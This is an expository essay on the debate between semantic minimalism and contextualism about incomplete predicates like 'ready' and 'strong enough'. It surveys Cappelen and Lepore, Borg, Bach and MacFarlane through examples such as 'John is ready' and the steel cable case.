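# Semantic minimalism and contextualism about incomplete predicates such as "ready", "enough" and "aligned"

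## The disputed sentences

Semantic minimalism and contextualism are rival positions in the philosophy of language about how much of what a speaker communicates comes from the meaning of her sentence and how much comes from the situation in which she utters it. They disagree about sentences such as "Jill is ready" and "Steel is not strong enough", which are grammatical but don't specify what Jill is ready for or what steel is too weak to do. Minimalists hold that such a sentence already has a content that is true or false. Contextualists hold that it has no such content until the situation supplies something more. The debate in its present form is about twenty years old. In *Semantic Minimalism*, a bibliography of the field, Vicente and Martínez Manrique (2010) single out Emma Borg's *Minimal Semantics* (2004) and Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore's *Insensitive Semantics* (2005) as the milestones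 on the minimalist side.

Zucchi (2022), in *The debate on context sensitivity*, quotes two scenes from Cappelen and Lepore's book in which a woman called Nina says "John is ready". In one scene, people are talking about exam preparation, and someone has asked whether John is well prepared. In the other, three people are about to leave an apartment and are dressing for heavy rain. The book doesn't specify John's condition. Suppose he has studied for weeks and is standing in the hallway in his socks, with no coat. "John is ready" seems false if someone says it at the apartment door. The same words seem true if a tutor discussing the exam on the telephone says them at that moment, even though John's condition is the same.

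An example with numbers makes the shift harder to shrug off. Cappelen and Lepore, in *Radical and Moderate Pragmatics*, set out a case of the kind their opponents rely on. Smith has dieted for eight weeks, and one morning, naked and before breakfast, he steps on a scale that reads 80kg. Later he is wearing a heavy overcoat and has eaten an enormous lunch. A friend who wants to tell Smith's co-workers about the diet can say "Smith weighs 80kg" and seem to speak truly. At the same moment Smith is about to enter an elevator that can carry no more than an extra 80kg, and there the same sentence seems false, and might get somebody killed. (Whether "weighs" really belongs in the same group as "ready" is itself in dispute.)

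"Steel isn't strong enough", which the same paper discusses, also varies in this way. It is true if the topic is a cable several hundred kilometres long that has to hang under its own weight, and it may well be false if the topic is a garage roof. But someone who is asked whether the sentence is true, with no topic in view, will naturally reply "strong enough for what?" The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Context-Sensitivity* treats these as the starting points of two separate arguments. Context-shifting arguments start from a judgement that changes between situations, which suggests that something varies from one use to the next. Incompleteness arguments start from people's inability to reach any judgement at all, which suggests that something is missing. For example, people told only that Anna is ready cannot say whether that is true.

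An incomplete predicate is one that seems to need a further argument, which the speaker may leave unstated. "Jill is ready" is a bare sentence because nothing follows "ready", and "for the exam" is one possible completion of it. Kent Bach (2006), in *The Excluded Middle*, gives "late", "eligible", "superior" and "informed" as further examples of incomplete predicates.

Everyone in the debate agrees that Nina communicates different things in the two scenes. They disagree about how much of the difference is part of the sentence's meaning. *Semantic content and utterance context* (Borg and Fisher 2021) quotes Hansen and Chemla, who separate the experiment, which collects people's judgements about imagined uses of an expression, from the argument that the expression's meaning best explains those judgements. In *A Tall Tale*, Cappelen and Lepore accept such judgements about "tall" but reject the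 argument. They grant that a speaker may use a sentence containing "tall" to say something true in one conversation and something false in another, but deny that this is a reliable guide to what the sentence means.

### What the sentence says and what the speaker means

A proposition is a content that can be true or false, and that a person can believe or assert. Different sentences can express the same proposition. If John says "I am hungry" and Mary says of him "John is hungry", their sentences differ in meaning, since only John can use the first to say that John is hungry, but they express the same proposition. Its truth condition is the way things have to be for it to be true, here that John is hungry.

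Many theorists hold that knowing what a sentence means is knowing its truth conditions, or what would make it true, and that a word's meaning is what it contributes to the truth conditions of sentences containing it. Sentences such as "John is ready" are awkward for this view. Every competent English speaker understands the sentence and so should know what would make it true, but it is not obvious that they do unless someone tells them what John is supposed to be ready for, such as an exam or rain.

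The semantic content of a sentence is the meaning it gets from its words and structure, once pronouns, tense and the like have their values. A speaker can mean something quite different by uttering it. In Borg and Fisher's example, a person points at a cow and says "That is a horse". This may work as a joke or a metaphor, but it gives no reason to think that the English word "horse" applies to cows.

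Most later authors start from H. Paul Grice's version of this difference, which he presented in lectures at Harvard in 1967 and partly published as *Logic and conversation* (1975). Grice distinguished what a speaker says from what she implicates, that is, what she means without saying it. In an example from Allott's *Conversational Implicature* (2018), Benjamin asks Amelia whether she is having some chocolate cake, and she says that she is on a diet. By saying this, she implicates that she is not having cake. Benjamin can work this out because he assumes that she is cooperating, and her remark would not otherwise answer his question.

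Even what is said depends partly on the situation. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a guest at a party points to Bob and remarks, "That guest is thirsty". From knowing English alone, the hearer can tell that the remark is true if the person pointed at is thirsty. To learn that the remark is about Bob, he has to see whom the speaker has in mind. Only then can he infer the implicature, that it would be nice to bring Bob some champagne.

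Where in this scheme does "for the exam" go? It does not sit easily among the implicatures. Amelia's hearer starts from a complete claim, that she is on a diet, which would remain true even if she went on to eat the cake. Take the exam out of Nina's remark and it is hard to say which complete claim is left over for the hearer to reason from. (A minimalist will answer that what is left is the claim that John is ready. Whether that is an answer is a large part of the quarrel.)

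But it is also hard to count "for the exam" as part of what is said. Grice wanted what a person says to be "closely related to the conventional meaning of the words", and no word in "John is ready" stands for an exam. Borg and Fisher trace the problem to Grice's notion of what is said, which must both stay close to the words and be part of what the speaker means. One content meets both requirements for "I'm on a diet", but no single content does for a bare sentence like "John is ready". On Borg and Fisher's account, minimalists keep content close to the words, contextualists give priority to what the speaker communicates, and some theorists try to meet both requirements by finding structure in the sentence that is not visible on its surface.

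### Context-dependence that nearly everyone accepts

Minimalists and contextualists agree that context matters. Borg and Fisher say they know of nobody who holds that a sentence's meaning does not depend on context at all. They list three uncontroversial kinds of context dependence, with examples from J. K. Rowling's 2008 Harvard speech. "Ready" does not look like a clear case of any of them.

Pronouns, tense and a few related words are the most familiar context-sensitive expressions. When Rowling told her audience that she was not going to "stand here and tell you that failure is fun", the reference of "here" and "you" depended on where she was speaking and to whom. Each such word has a rule that links its reference to a feature of the situation. The rule for "I", roughly, is that it refers to whoever is speaking. Cappelen and Lepore call these expressions the Basic Set, which includes "I",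 "you", "that", "here", "now", the markers of tense and perhaps a few nouns such as "enemy".

An example from Zucchi shows the limits of these rules for "ready". Leo says "I am ready" at 3pm on 12 November 2021. Supplying the values for the pronoun and the tense gives the result that Leo is ready at 3pm on 12 November 2021. Those values don't settle whether he is ready to take an exam, to leave, or to start a game.

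Ellipsis is different, because the speaker leaves out words that the hearer can recover from earlier talk. Rowling's "Simply because failure meant a stripping away of the inessential" is not a whole sentence. Its missing beginning comes from the question she had just asked, which was why she was talking about the benefits of failure. "Jill is ready" may occasionally work this way, as a clipped answer to "Is Jill ready for the exam?" But three people pulling on raincoats may not have spoken all morning before one of them says "John is ready". Then there are no earlier words to recover, and "John is ready" is already a whole sentence.

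An ambiguous word has several meanings, and the hearer has to choose between them. "Press", for example, can mean the newspapers or a device for squeezing things. If "ready" were ambiguous, it would need one dictionary entry for exams, another for rain, another for eating snails, and one for everything else a person can prepare for. Children learn "ready" without trouble, but nobody could learn a word with that many entries.

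Vagueness does not explain the puzzle either. It is unclear how much revision makes a student ready for an exam, but even if we set an exact threshold, a hearer might still not know that the speaker was talking about an exam.

On their opponents' behalf, Cappelen and Lepore ask whether a sentence has a truth condition once we have settled the meaning of every word in it and the rules for combining them, resolved every ambiguity, made every vague term precise, and fixed what each referring expression refers to. Radical opponents of minimalism say that no sentence does. Moderate opponents say that many do, but that "Steel isn't strong enough" and "Tipper is ready" do not.

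### Three claims that cannot all be true

One way to organise the answers is to set out three claims. Each is attractive taken alone, and together they are inconsistent.

- Every declarative sentence expresses a proposition when someone utters it and its pronouns and tense have their values.
- Context adds nothing to what a sentence expresses beyond the values of pronouns, tense and the like.
- "Jill is ready", on its own, with only its tense fixed, expresses no proposition.

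Anyone who wants a consistent view of "Jill is ready" has to reject at least one of three claims, though any two of them are consistent. The first is that every declarative sentence in use expresses a proposition. The second is that context contributes only a time to what "Jill is ready" expresses. The third is that the words and the time together do not determine a proposition.

Each of these claims is appealing. The claim that every declarative sentence expresses a proposition, which Bach calls Propositionalism, is a fancy version of the schoolroom saying that a complete sentence expresses a complete thought. The limit on context cleanly separates word meaning and grammar from the many uses that speakers make of sentences. The claim about Jill relies only on a question that occurs to almost everyone, "ready for what?"

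Minimalists reject the claim that "Jill is ready" expresses no proposition, and say that it expresses the proposition that Jill is ready. Bach rejects Propositionalism, and says that the sentence's content is only part of a proposition and that the speaker means more than this. Contextualists reject the limit on context, and say that what Nina's utterance expresses includes the exam or the rain, depending on the situation.

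Minimalists need not accept Propositionalism, the view that every grammatical sentence has a propositional content, although Bach accuses Cappelen and Lepore of assuming it. In *Kent Bach on Minimalism for Dummies*, Cappelen and Lepore deny that any argument in their book depends on this view, and they do not claim to have shown that it is true. They can therefore argue that sentences with "ready" express propositions without arguing that every English sentence does.

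Contextualists agree on little beyond rejecting the limit. Indexicalists such as Jason Stanley think the sentence contains a hidden slot that context fills. They would lengthen the list of context-sensitive items but keep the principle that grammar controls what context may add. François Recanati and others think hearers add material that no word or slot requires. Charles Travis holds that no predicate, whether or not it looks incomplete, is true or false of anything except on an occasion of use. Borg and Fisher arrange these views on a spectrum from minimalism to Travis's view. They also include semantic relativism, which holds that a sentence's content stays the same while its truth depends on further features of the context. They concede that a single spectrum hides some real differences between the views.

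Bach is the hardest to place on such a line, and the labels the literature gives him are unreliable. He calls his view Radical Semantic Minimalism because it gives context as small a role as Cappelen and Lepore's view does and posits fewer propositions. Cappelen and Lepore class him as a moderate contextualist. Borg and Fisher also class him as a contextualist, because he holds that completing a bare sentence is a free process that no word or piece of syntax requires. Bach's *Minimalism for dummies* replies to Cappelen and Lepore that incompleteness is not a form of context sensitivity, and Falcato, in *On occasion*, also finds the contextualist label misleading.

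This disagreement is partly about which criterion to use in classifying the views. Borg and Fisher classify them by how one gets from the words to a complete content, and by that criterion Bach does resemble Recanati. But Bach agrees with the minimalists that the added material is not part of what the sentence expresses. The three claims above depend on this second criterion, so it is better here to count him as neither a contextualist nor a minimalist of the usual kind.

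Philosophers use "contextualism" more or less broadly. *A Tall Tale* applies it to anyone who finds more context-sensitivity in meaning than is generally recognised, including indexicalists. Borg and Fisher reserve it for those who believe in free additions, and warn that contextualism about the verb "know", a familiar position in the theory of knowledge, may or may not be a case of it. The uses of "nihilism" are even more confusing. Cappelen and Josh Dever, whom Zucchi quotes, call philosophers who share Bach's view nihilistic minimalists, because they deny that the minimal content is true or false. Ball, in *What is Semantic Content?*, calls Bach's view Propositional Radicalism, and uses "Nihilism" for Paul Pietroski's much more drastic claim that there is no semantic content.

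## Minimalism and the thin proposition

According to minimalists, "Jill is ready" means that Jill is ready. Cappelen and Lepore give this kind of answer for sentence after sentence. Any utterance of "Rudolf has had breakfast", once its tense has a value, expresses the proposition that Rudolf has had breakfast, and is true just in case he has. "Ready" gets the same treatment:

"Jill is ready" is true if and only if Jill is ready.

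They arrive at this schema by way of the Basic Set, their short list of context-sensitive expressions. Context affects semantic content, on their view, only where the grammar of one of these calls for it. "Ready" isn't in the set. It therefore contributes the same thing to every utterance of "Jill is ready", whoever is speaking and whatever the topic. Minimalists call the resulting content a minimal proposition. It is a thin proposition, in that nothing in it corresponds to an exam, a rainstorm or anything else Jill might be ready for. (Cappelen and Lepore defend the shortness of the list with tests for context-sensitivity, though Leslie (2007) argues that by one of these tests "ready" and "enough" belong on it.)

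Vallée (2006), in *Insensitive Enough Semantics*, applies the schema to "Steel is strong enough" and complains that the result is trivial. Some of the triviality comes from having English on both sides. "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white" has the same form, but it is informative to someone who knows no German. Bach's more serious complaint is that the schema begs the question, since if the sentence on the left is incomplete, so is the copy of it on the right. Vallée adds that a hearer who learns only that steel is strong enough will wonder why that is relevant.

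### Many assertions in one utterance

Cappelen and Lepore agree that a speaker at the apartment door who says "John is ready" wants to get across more than the thin proposition. They account for the rest with speech act pluralism, the view that a speaker who utters one sentence asserts indefinitely many propositions, of which the sentence's semantic content is just one. Zucchi illustrates the view with a case from Cappelen and Dever. The police are questioning Jones about Smith's murder, and he says, "I'm the one who killed Smith". The police can correctly tell the press that Jones said he was the murderer, or that he said he was guilty. If Smith was a Swede, and this matters to the audience, someone can correctly report that Jones said he killed a Swede, although there is nothing about Sweden in his sentence.

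On this view, what a speaker asserts depends on her intentions, her audience, the earlier conversation and the situation of people who later report her remark. Cappelen and Lepore believe they are alone in defending the last of these claims. They also hold that a speaker can assert things that don't follow from the semantic content of her sentence, or are even incompatible with it.

Nina therefore asserts in both scenes that John is ready. In the exam conversation she also asserts that he is ready for the exam, and in the hallway she also asserts that he is ready for the rain. People who judge her hallway remark false are reacting to the claim about the rain, not to the semantic content of her sentence.

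MacFarlane, in *Semantic Minimalism and Nonindexical Contextualism*, grants that this deflects one argument against thin propositions but says it does nothing to make their existence plausible. The Jones case tends to support him. Every report of what Jones said builds on a clear claim, that he killed Smith. With "John is ready", the dispute is over whether there is any such claim, and a theory of what else Nina asserts can't settle that.

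### What is it to be just ready?

The natural objection is that nobody is just ready, because readiness has to be readiness for something.

Cappelen and Lepore reply that this is a question for metaphysicians. Some people dance by stepping and some, like Martha Graham, by crawling around the floor. Some dance to music, and some slide on ice. A semanticist can say that "dances" applies to whatever has the property that makes all these activities dancing, and leave it to others to say what that property is. Likewise, people eat soup or sandwiches, with spoons or with their fingers, and nobody demands a theory of eating before accepting that "eats" has a meaning. Paintings, jokes and people can all be funny, perhaps because they tend to produce a certain reaction in an audience, but that too is a theory of funniness, and a semanticist doesn't need it to give the meaning of "funny".

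Cappelen and Lepore extend the point to incomplete predicates in a footnote that Bach quotes from their book. One person has had enough wine, another has had enough turkey, and a third has had enough cocaine. Cappelen and Lepore hold that these people have something in common, because all three have had enough. They call the question of what makes this true "the problem of the metaphysics of enoughness", and they do not think semanticists have to solve it.

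Cappelen and Lepore reluctantly offer some amateur metaphysics for "tall". A thing might be tall if it is tall relative to some comparison class, a proposal they call exceedingly unpromising. Perhaps each thing has a privileged class, such as its natural kind, or perhaps its circumstances at a given time determine which class matters. Or being tall might be being taller than the average of everything that has a height. They don't choose among these proposals. The one about circumstances is the most interesting to apply to "ready". It would make John ready if he is prepared for whatever his own situation requires. If his situation requires a coat and he isn't wearing one, then "John is ready" is false even when the tutor says it on the telephone, since John's situation is the same whoever is talking about him.

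Cappelen and Lepore also turn the objection against contextualists. In a passage that Zucchi quotes, they say that someone baffled by readiness should be equally baffled by readiness for an exam, since there are indefinitely many ways of being ready for one. They make the same argument about giraffes in much more detail. A giraffe's height could be measured from its hoof to the tip of its ear or to its snout, and its neck could be stretched by the giraffe itself or by a machine. Giraffes, they report, also shrink a little after a bath. And a giraffe that is tall for a French giraffe may not be tall compared with all the giraffes that have ever lived. So contextualists who replace "tall" with "tall for a giraffe" have only postponed the question of what counts as tall.

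This is a good argument against the demand that a sentence answer every question of this kind before it can express a proposition, since no sentence could meet it. It does less to remove the original puzzle, because people don't treat the two cases alike. Someone told that Anna is ready for the exam may be unsure how much revision that takes but has a fair idea of what to check, while someone told only that she is ready asks what she is ready for.

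The comparison with dancing has a further weakness. Anyone who is dancing a tango is dancing. If anyone who is ready for a party is likewise ready, then nearly everyone is ready nearly all the time, since nearly everyone is ready for something. Borg pointed out a problem with negation too, in a 2007 passage that Zucchi quotes. Jill may be ready to go to the party but not ready to take the exam. "Jill is ready" and "Jill is not ready" then both seem to be true, yet for Cappelen and Lepore one is the negation of the other. They can avoid the contradiction by saying that being ready for a party isn't enough for being ready, but then "ready" doesn't work like "dancing", and they need another reason to think there is a property of just being ready.

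Speech act pluralism gives minimalists a partial defence. A speaker who says "Jill is ready" about the party and "Jill isn't ready" about the exam asserts two compatible things, along with two thin propositions that contradict each other. Nobody notices the contradiction because nobody is interested in the thin propositions. But it follows that a careful and well-informed person contradicts herself whenever she talks this way.

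### Borg's version

Emma Borg arrives at thin propositions differently. In an interview with Richard Marshall for the magazine *3:AM*, she describes minimalism as the claim that every well-formed declarative sentence yields a content that is true or false, and that its words and their arrangement fully determine this content. Grasping the content is therefore "word-reading and not mind-reading". In her example, "Jill took out her key and opened the door" is true even if Jill took out the key and then kicked the door down, although most people take the sentence to mean that she opened the door with the key.

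Borg bases her case for such contents, in *Minimal Semantics* (2004), largely on the psychology of language. According to a review in Times Higher Education, she accepts Jerry Fodor's view that the mind processes syntax and meaning in a module, a specialised system with no access to the rest of what a person knows. Working out what a speaker has in mind can draw on any knowledge, so a module couldn't deliver something true or false if people had to work that out first. Borg concludes that the module delivers a truth-evaluable content without help from context. She told Marshall that she doesn't know whether the mind is modular and that this is a question for other disciplines. Even if the mind is modular, her conclusion also requires the premise that the module delivers a whole proposition rather than part of one, which Bach denies.

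Borg's minimalism is also stricter than Cappelen and Lepore's, which she criticizes in *Minimalism versus Contextualism in Semantics* (2007) as not minimal enough. They give a list of context-sensitive expressions, while she gives a criterion. As Borg and Fisher explain it, an expression is context-sensitive if and only if its dictionary entry or its syntax specifies that it is. Linguists could therefore discover new cases, though Borg expects few. She also holds that hearers must be able to work out semantic content by deduction, without inferring what is in the speaker's mind, whereas Cappelen and Lepore allow such inferences. She doesn't think that speakers always mean the thin proposition, or that hearers always recover it.

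Cappelen and Lepore can leave open whether every declarative sentence expresses a proposition, but Borg can't, so she needs a response to every apparently incomplete sentence her opponents raise. Borg and Fisher summarise the options she considers in *Pursuing Meaning* (2012). A minimalist may concede that a particular word is context-sensitive or ambiguous. She may posit an unpronounced constituent whose value doesn't vary with context, so that "Rowling was set free" has the underlying form "Rowling was set free from something". Or she may insist, like Cappelen and Lepore, that the content is complete as it stands, or at least no less complete than contents nobody worries about.

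Borg chooses between these word by word, and for "safe" she considers ambiguity. Ku (2017) sets out the problem in *On the Very Idea of a Minimal Proposition* with examples from Recanati. Safe children are ones that nothing can harm, but a safe shovel is one that won't harm anybody. Borg suggests that "safe" may need two entries, one for being safe from something and one for being safe to something. Ambiguity is hopeless for "ready" because it would require too many dictionary entries. "Safe" avoids this problem because its two entries differ only in the role of the missing item, so Borg does not need a separate entry for each danger.

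For "ready" she favours an unpronounced constituent. In a passage that Ku quotes, the word "always means ready", and its meaning is just the property it refers to. But English speakers also classify it as a two-place adjective, which needs both a subject and an object, so the logical form of any sentence containing it has a place before "ready" and another after it. Ku explains that when nobody supplies an object, "Alex is ready" means that someone called Alex is ready for something. The second place holds "something" on every occasion, and context doesn't replace it with the exam or the rain.

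Ku doubts that such a skeletal content, produced by grammatical analysis, can be true or false at all. This seems too harsh for "ready". Borg's proposition that Alex is ready for something is odd to say, but it has ordinary truth conditions and is true if there is even one thing Alex is ready for. Ku's doubt has more force against Cappelen and Lepore's proposition that Alex is just ready. The problem with Borg's proposition is that it is so easily true, and that its negation is either far too strong or far too weak.

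### "Strong enough for something"

"Strong enough" also takes a "for" phrase, so the treatment of "ready" extends easily to it. "Steel is strong enough" then means that there is something steel is strong enough for. The sentence is true because steel is strong enough for a teaspoon.

Adding "not" gives the sentence both a negation and an unpronounced "something". Its meaning then depends on which has the other in its scope.

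- If the negation has wide scope, the sentence means that there is nothing steel is strong enough for. In symbols this is ¬∃x S(x), where S(x) stands for "steel is strong enough for x".
- If the negation has narrow scope, the sentence means that there is something steel is not strong enough for, or ∃x ¬S(x).

The wide-scope reading is true only if steel isn't strong enough for any purpose. It is false because steel is strong enough for a teaspoon. The narrow-scope reading is true if there is at least one purpose for which steel isn't strong enough, and an enormously long hanging cable is one.

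Neither reading matches what people use the sentence to claim. Suppose an engineer discussing the cable says, correctly, that steel is not strong enough. With wide scope, her sentence is false. If a builder wrongly says the same thing about a garage roof, his sentence is true with narrow scope, because of a cable he has never thought about. Zucchi makes the wide-scope point with "ready". Someone looks at Leo's practice exam results and says "Leo is not ready". If "ready" meant "ready for something", she would have said that Leo is ready for nothing, which she plainly didn't assert.

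Giving the negation wide scope is more natural. "Jill has not eaten" means that there is nothing she has eaten, and would not be true merely because there is some dish she hasn't touched. Wide scope also keeps "Jill is not ready" as the denial of "Jill is ready", but it makes "is not ready" false of almost everybody. With narrow scope, both sentences can be true, as Borg thought they could be when Jill is ready for the party but not for the exam. But then "Jill is not ready" is no longer the denial of "Jill is ready".

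Borg can accept that many sensible remarks are literally false, since she doesn't require speakers to mean the thin proposition. The engineer's sentence is false, but the engineer communicates a true claim, and people act on that claim. How much the literal falsehood matters depends on what one thinks literal content is for, and Borg does hold speakers liable for the literal content of what they say.

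Cappelen and Lepore avoid the problem by denying, as Bach notes, that "Art is ready" expresses the proposition that Art is ready for something or other. They insist that it expresses only the proposition that Art is ready. This is hard to reconcile with their example of wine, turkey and cocaine. The three people in it obviously share the property of having had enough of something or other. But Bach objects that, by Cappelen and Lepore's own account, "has had enough" doesn't express that property, and the example doesn't show that there is a further one.

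### The possible worlds in which someone is just ready

MacFarlane agrees with Cappelen and Lepore that semanticists don't have to do metaphysics, but thinks they have misunderstood why people resist thin propositions. He puts the problem in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. On the standard view, a proposition is true in some worlds and false in others, and its intension is the function that pairs each world with a truth value. MacFarlane asks in which worlds the thin proposition is true, and calls this the intension problem.

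His example is his niece Chiara, who is seven and four and a half feet tall. "Chiara is tall" seems true when he says it with other seven-year-olds in mind, but false when her basketball coach says it while assigning positions. Both remarks are supposed to share the thin proposition that she is just plain tall. Being tall for a seven-year-old is surely a way of being tall, so the thin proposition should be true in every world in which Chiara is tall for her age. But being tall compared with an ant is also a way of being tall. Extending this reasoning leads to a proposition that is true wherever Chiara has any height at all. The same reasoning makes her short in every world where she isn't gigantic. She is then both tall and short in nearly every world, which most people would consider impossible.

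Cappelen and Lepore aren't committed to that result, since they leave the nature of tallness open. MacFarlane objects that on their view there must be some answer, even if nobody knows it, and speakers behave as though there were none. He imagines someone watching ants on a pavement, one of them much larger than the rest. "That's a big one," she says. Later, as it squeezes through a crack, she remarks on how small it is. A minimalist asks her which it is. She explains that it's big for an ant and small compared with most other things in view. He replies that he isn't asking about those properties, but whether the ant is just plain big or just plain small.

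The question whether the ant is big, full stop, seems completely out of place, and even "I have no idea" would be a strange reply. If "big" always expressed the same property, the question should make sense, even if it were hard to answer, like a question about the ant's exact weight. The same is true in the hallway example, where everyone agrees that John is ready for the exam but not for the rain. Someone who then asked whether he was ready, full stop, would not have found a further fact about John to investigate.

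MacFarlane considers two replies that Cappelen and Lepore could give, each of which creates a problem for their view. The first is that speakers reject the question because they are aware only of the richer things they assert and not of the thin proposition. But Cappelen and Lepore also say that the thin proposition is what speaker and audience can count on each other to grasp when they know little about each other's situation, and people can't rely on something they are unaware of. The second reply is that speakers are confused about their own words and wrongly take "big" to be context-sensitive. But much of the evidence for minimalism comes from how ordinary speakers report one another's remarks, and if speakers are confused about their words, contextualists can dismiss that evidence as a product of the same confusion.

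### A constant proposition with a shifting standard

MacFarlane then suggests that minimalists can repair their view by keeping the thin proposition and giving up the assumption that a possible world is enough to make it true or false.

Borg and Fisher describe a precedent in one treatment of tense, on which the content that Rowling has a daughter doesn't include a date. Her daughter was born in 1993, so the same content is false relative to 1991 and true relative to 2008. A proposition therefore has a truth value only relative to a world and a time. For MacFarlane, a proposition is true or false relative to a world and a "counts-as" parameter instead. This parameter is a function that assigns an intension to every property, and so fixes what a thing has to be like to count as having it.

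On this view, Nina expresses the same proposition in both scenes, that John is ready. Both scenes are in the actual world, but the proposition is neither true nor false relative to that world alone. It also needs a counts-as function, which is determined by the topic of the conversation and the speaker's intentions. In the conversation about the exam, being ready means being ready for the exam. John has studied for weeks, so the proposition is true relative to that function and the actual world. In the hallway conversation, the function requires being ready for rain, and the same proposition is false because John is in his socks.

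On MacFarlane's view, the ant question is a bad one because the minimalist has deliberately brought up two incompatible standards, the one in force when the ant was big and the one in force when it was small, and the conversation no longer settles on either. In an ordinary conversation, one standard is in force, so someone can ask whether the ant is big and get an answer. MacFarlane lets the function apply to every property, including "tall for a giraffe", so Cappelen and Lepore's long list of ways to measure giraffes isn't a problem for him.

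The repair also undermines context-shifting arguments without appealing to speech act pluralism. These arguments infer a difference in the proposition expressed from a shift in truth value, which is valid only if everything else relevant to truth is the same in both conversations. "Bush won the US Presidential election in 2000" is true in one possible world and false in another, but this doesn't give it two meanings. If truth also depends on a counts-as function, both conversations must share that function as well as a world, and with "tall" or "ready" it is difficult or impossible to change the topic without changing the function.

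MacFarlane calls the view nonindexical contextualism. Context helps to decide whether "John is ready" is true, but "ready" isn't like "I", whose reference changes with the speaker. Sbisà, in *Contextualism Without Incompleteness*, counts the view among the solutions that avoid multiplying the propositions assigned to one sentence.

MacFarlane's account has a drawback for the minimalist. He points out that Cappelen and Lepore define "context-sensitive" in two ways, one based on the proposition that an utterance expresses and the other on its truth conditions. On his account, "ready" is insensitive to context by the first definition but sensitive to it by the second. The features of context that matter are the open-ended ones that radical contextualists have always stressed, such as the speaker's intentions and what the participants take for granted. Stefano Predelli had already proposed a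 very similar theory to make sense of radical contextualism, the position that Cappelen and Lepore wrote their book to refute.

MacFarlane's account also takes away some of the thin proposition's appeal. Cappelen and Lepore recommend the proposition because people outside the conversation can grasp it. An outsider can still grasp it on his account, but she could know everything about John's revision and his footwear and still be unable to say whether it was true. Borg and Fisher raise a related worry about all views of this kind. If a typewriter counts as old in one context and not in another while its age stays the same, it is unclear what property "old" could pick out.

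Borg would find the repair harder to accept than Cappelen and Lepore would. She holds in *Pursuing Meaning*, as quoted by Ku, that even without context people can get information from a sentence that is "capable of being true or false depending on how the world is". But MacFarlane's thin proposition has a truth value only relative to a world and a standard, and only a context can supply the standard.

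## Bach's view that the bare sentence expresses no proposition

Kent Bach rejects the thin proposition, whereas MacFarlane keeps it and changes what it takes to make it true. Bach holds that "Art is ready" is a grammatical English sentence and that each of its words has a meaning, but that the sentence doesn't express anything true or false.

### The propositional radical

Bach thinks of a proposition as a structure made of parts, called constituents. Words supply the constituents and syntax arranges them. In "Art admires Bart", the words supply two people and a relation, and the syntax determines who admires whom. In "Art is ready", the words supply Art, a time and readiness. If readiness always relates a person to something he is ready for, this structure lacks a constituent. The words and syntax supply nothing more, yet nobody could believe or assert the result. Bach calls it a propositional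 radical and warns that it is not a kind of proposition.

The speaker means a complete proposition even though the sentence does not express one. When Nina says "John is ready" in the hallway, she means that he is ready for the rain, though nothing in her sentence corresponds to "for the rain". She is still speaking literally, since she uses each word in its ordinary sense.

A sentence can have a gap even when no constituent is missing. Bach (1994), in *Conversational Impliciture*, gives the example "Willie almost robbed a bank". This could mean that Willie tried to rob a bank and nearly succeeded, that he barely refrained from robbing one, or that he robbed something else instead. The sentence doesn't settle how "almost" relates to the other constituents.

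Bach insists that this isn't contextualism, even though Nina's hearers need to know about the rain. Unlike "I", "ready" contributes the same thing in the hallway as in the conversation about the exam, so the content of "John is ready" is the same radical in both, and only what Nina means is different. Bach complains that contextualists assume that if something must be added in a context, the context must add it. On his account Nina adds it, and the raincoats help her hearers work out what she means.

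Vignolo (2015), in *Dummett's Legacy*, presents the last step of the contextualist argument as an inference to the best explanation. Each utterance of "Bradley is tall" seems to express something true or false, though not always the same thing, and contextualists explain this by claiming that "tall" is context-sensitive. Bach explains the case of "ready" differently, holding that people who judge Nina's remark true or false are judging what she means.

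### "Hungry" and "ready"

Bach argues that "Art is ready" has a gap by comparing "ready" with "hungry", which can also take a "for" phrase. Art may be hungry for snails, but "Art is hungry" can also mean that he is just plain hungry, in that he feels a need for food. Someone who says "Art is ready" can mean that he is ready to eat snails, but not that he is just plain ready, because according to Bach there is no such proposition.

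Bach thinks the same is true of his other incomplete predicates, including "late", "eligible" and "superior". A princess, for example, can't be late without being late for something, such as a party.

Grammar is a poor guide to which sentences have gaps. "Al has finished" is grammatical and "Al has completed" is not, although finishing and completing both require something to finish or complete. Bach concludes that this is a difference between the two verbs that their meanings do not explain.

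Bach also rejects the proposal that "Tipper is ready" means that Tipper is ready for something. If it did, a speaker should be able to utter the sentence literally and mean just that, but it seems that she can't without adding "for something". Borg can reply that speakers need not mean this proposition. Still, it would be strange if nobody could use so ordinary a sentence to convey its literal content.

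Bach's claim that no such proposition exists is open to the objection that he is using his intuitions about English to settle a metaphysical question. Vignolo shows how to avoid this objection with an argument that needs no premise about which properties exist. Even if there is a property of being just tall, a theory that made it the meaning of "tall" would conflict with any account on which learning a word is learning to use it as its meaning requires, because speakers can't apply "tall" until they have a comparison in mind. The argument works equally well for "ready".

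### Completion and expansion

Grice's scheme did not easily accommodate "for the exam", which seemed to be neither part of what Nina says nor something she implicates. Bach treats it as a completion, his term for material that a radical needs to become a proposition. Expansion adds material to what is already a proposition, because the speaker means something more specific or otherwise slightly different.

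Bach's example of expansion is a mother whose son is crying over a cut finger. She tells him, "You're not going to die." Her sentence expresses a complete but false proposition, since the boy will die someday. She means that he won't die from the cut, and if he asked whether he was going to live forever, he would be missing a point she had made clearly. Some utterances need both completion and expansion. "Everybody is coming" must be completed with a destination, such as the speaker's party, and then expanded, probably to everybody in her class.

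Bach calls what the speaker communicates in either case an "impliciture", as distinct from Grice's "implicature". An impliciture builds on the sentence's own content. By contrast, someone who says "It's after 10" may implicate that a restaurant is closed, which is a separate proposition from the one about the time.

Devitt (2013), in *Unresponsive Bach*, objects to such an austere notion of what is said, and calls the principle that ties it to the structure of the sentence "the tyranny of syntax". Another question is how a hearer begins to infer what the speaker means. Reasons can be true or false, but a propositional radical can't, so it seems useless as a premise. Ball, who doesn't share Bach's view, suggests that the hearer can reason from the fact that the sentence has that radical as its meaning. This claim about the sentence is true or false even if the radical is not.

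### The truth schema again

Bach reads Cappelen and Lepore as relying mainly on the truth schema to show that bare sentences express propositions. He objects that the schema begs the question, which fits his view of content. If "Art is ready" expresses only a propositional radical, repeating those words after "if and only if" doesn't state a truth condition. Anyone can write down the schema whether or not the sentence expresses a proposition, so it is no evidence that the sentence does.

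Some people complain that the schema doesn't help them find out whether Art is ready. Cappelen and Lepore reply that a truth condition needn't come with a method of checking it, and that demanding one is verificationism, which they consider false. This is a fair reply to that complaint, but it doesn't address Bach's objection that there may be no truth condition to check.

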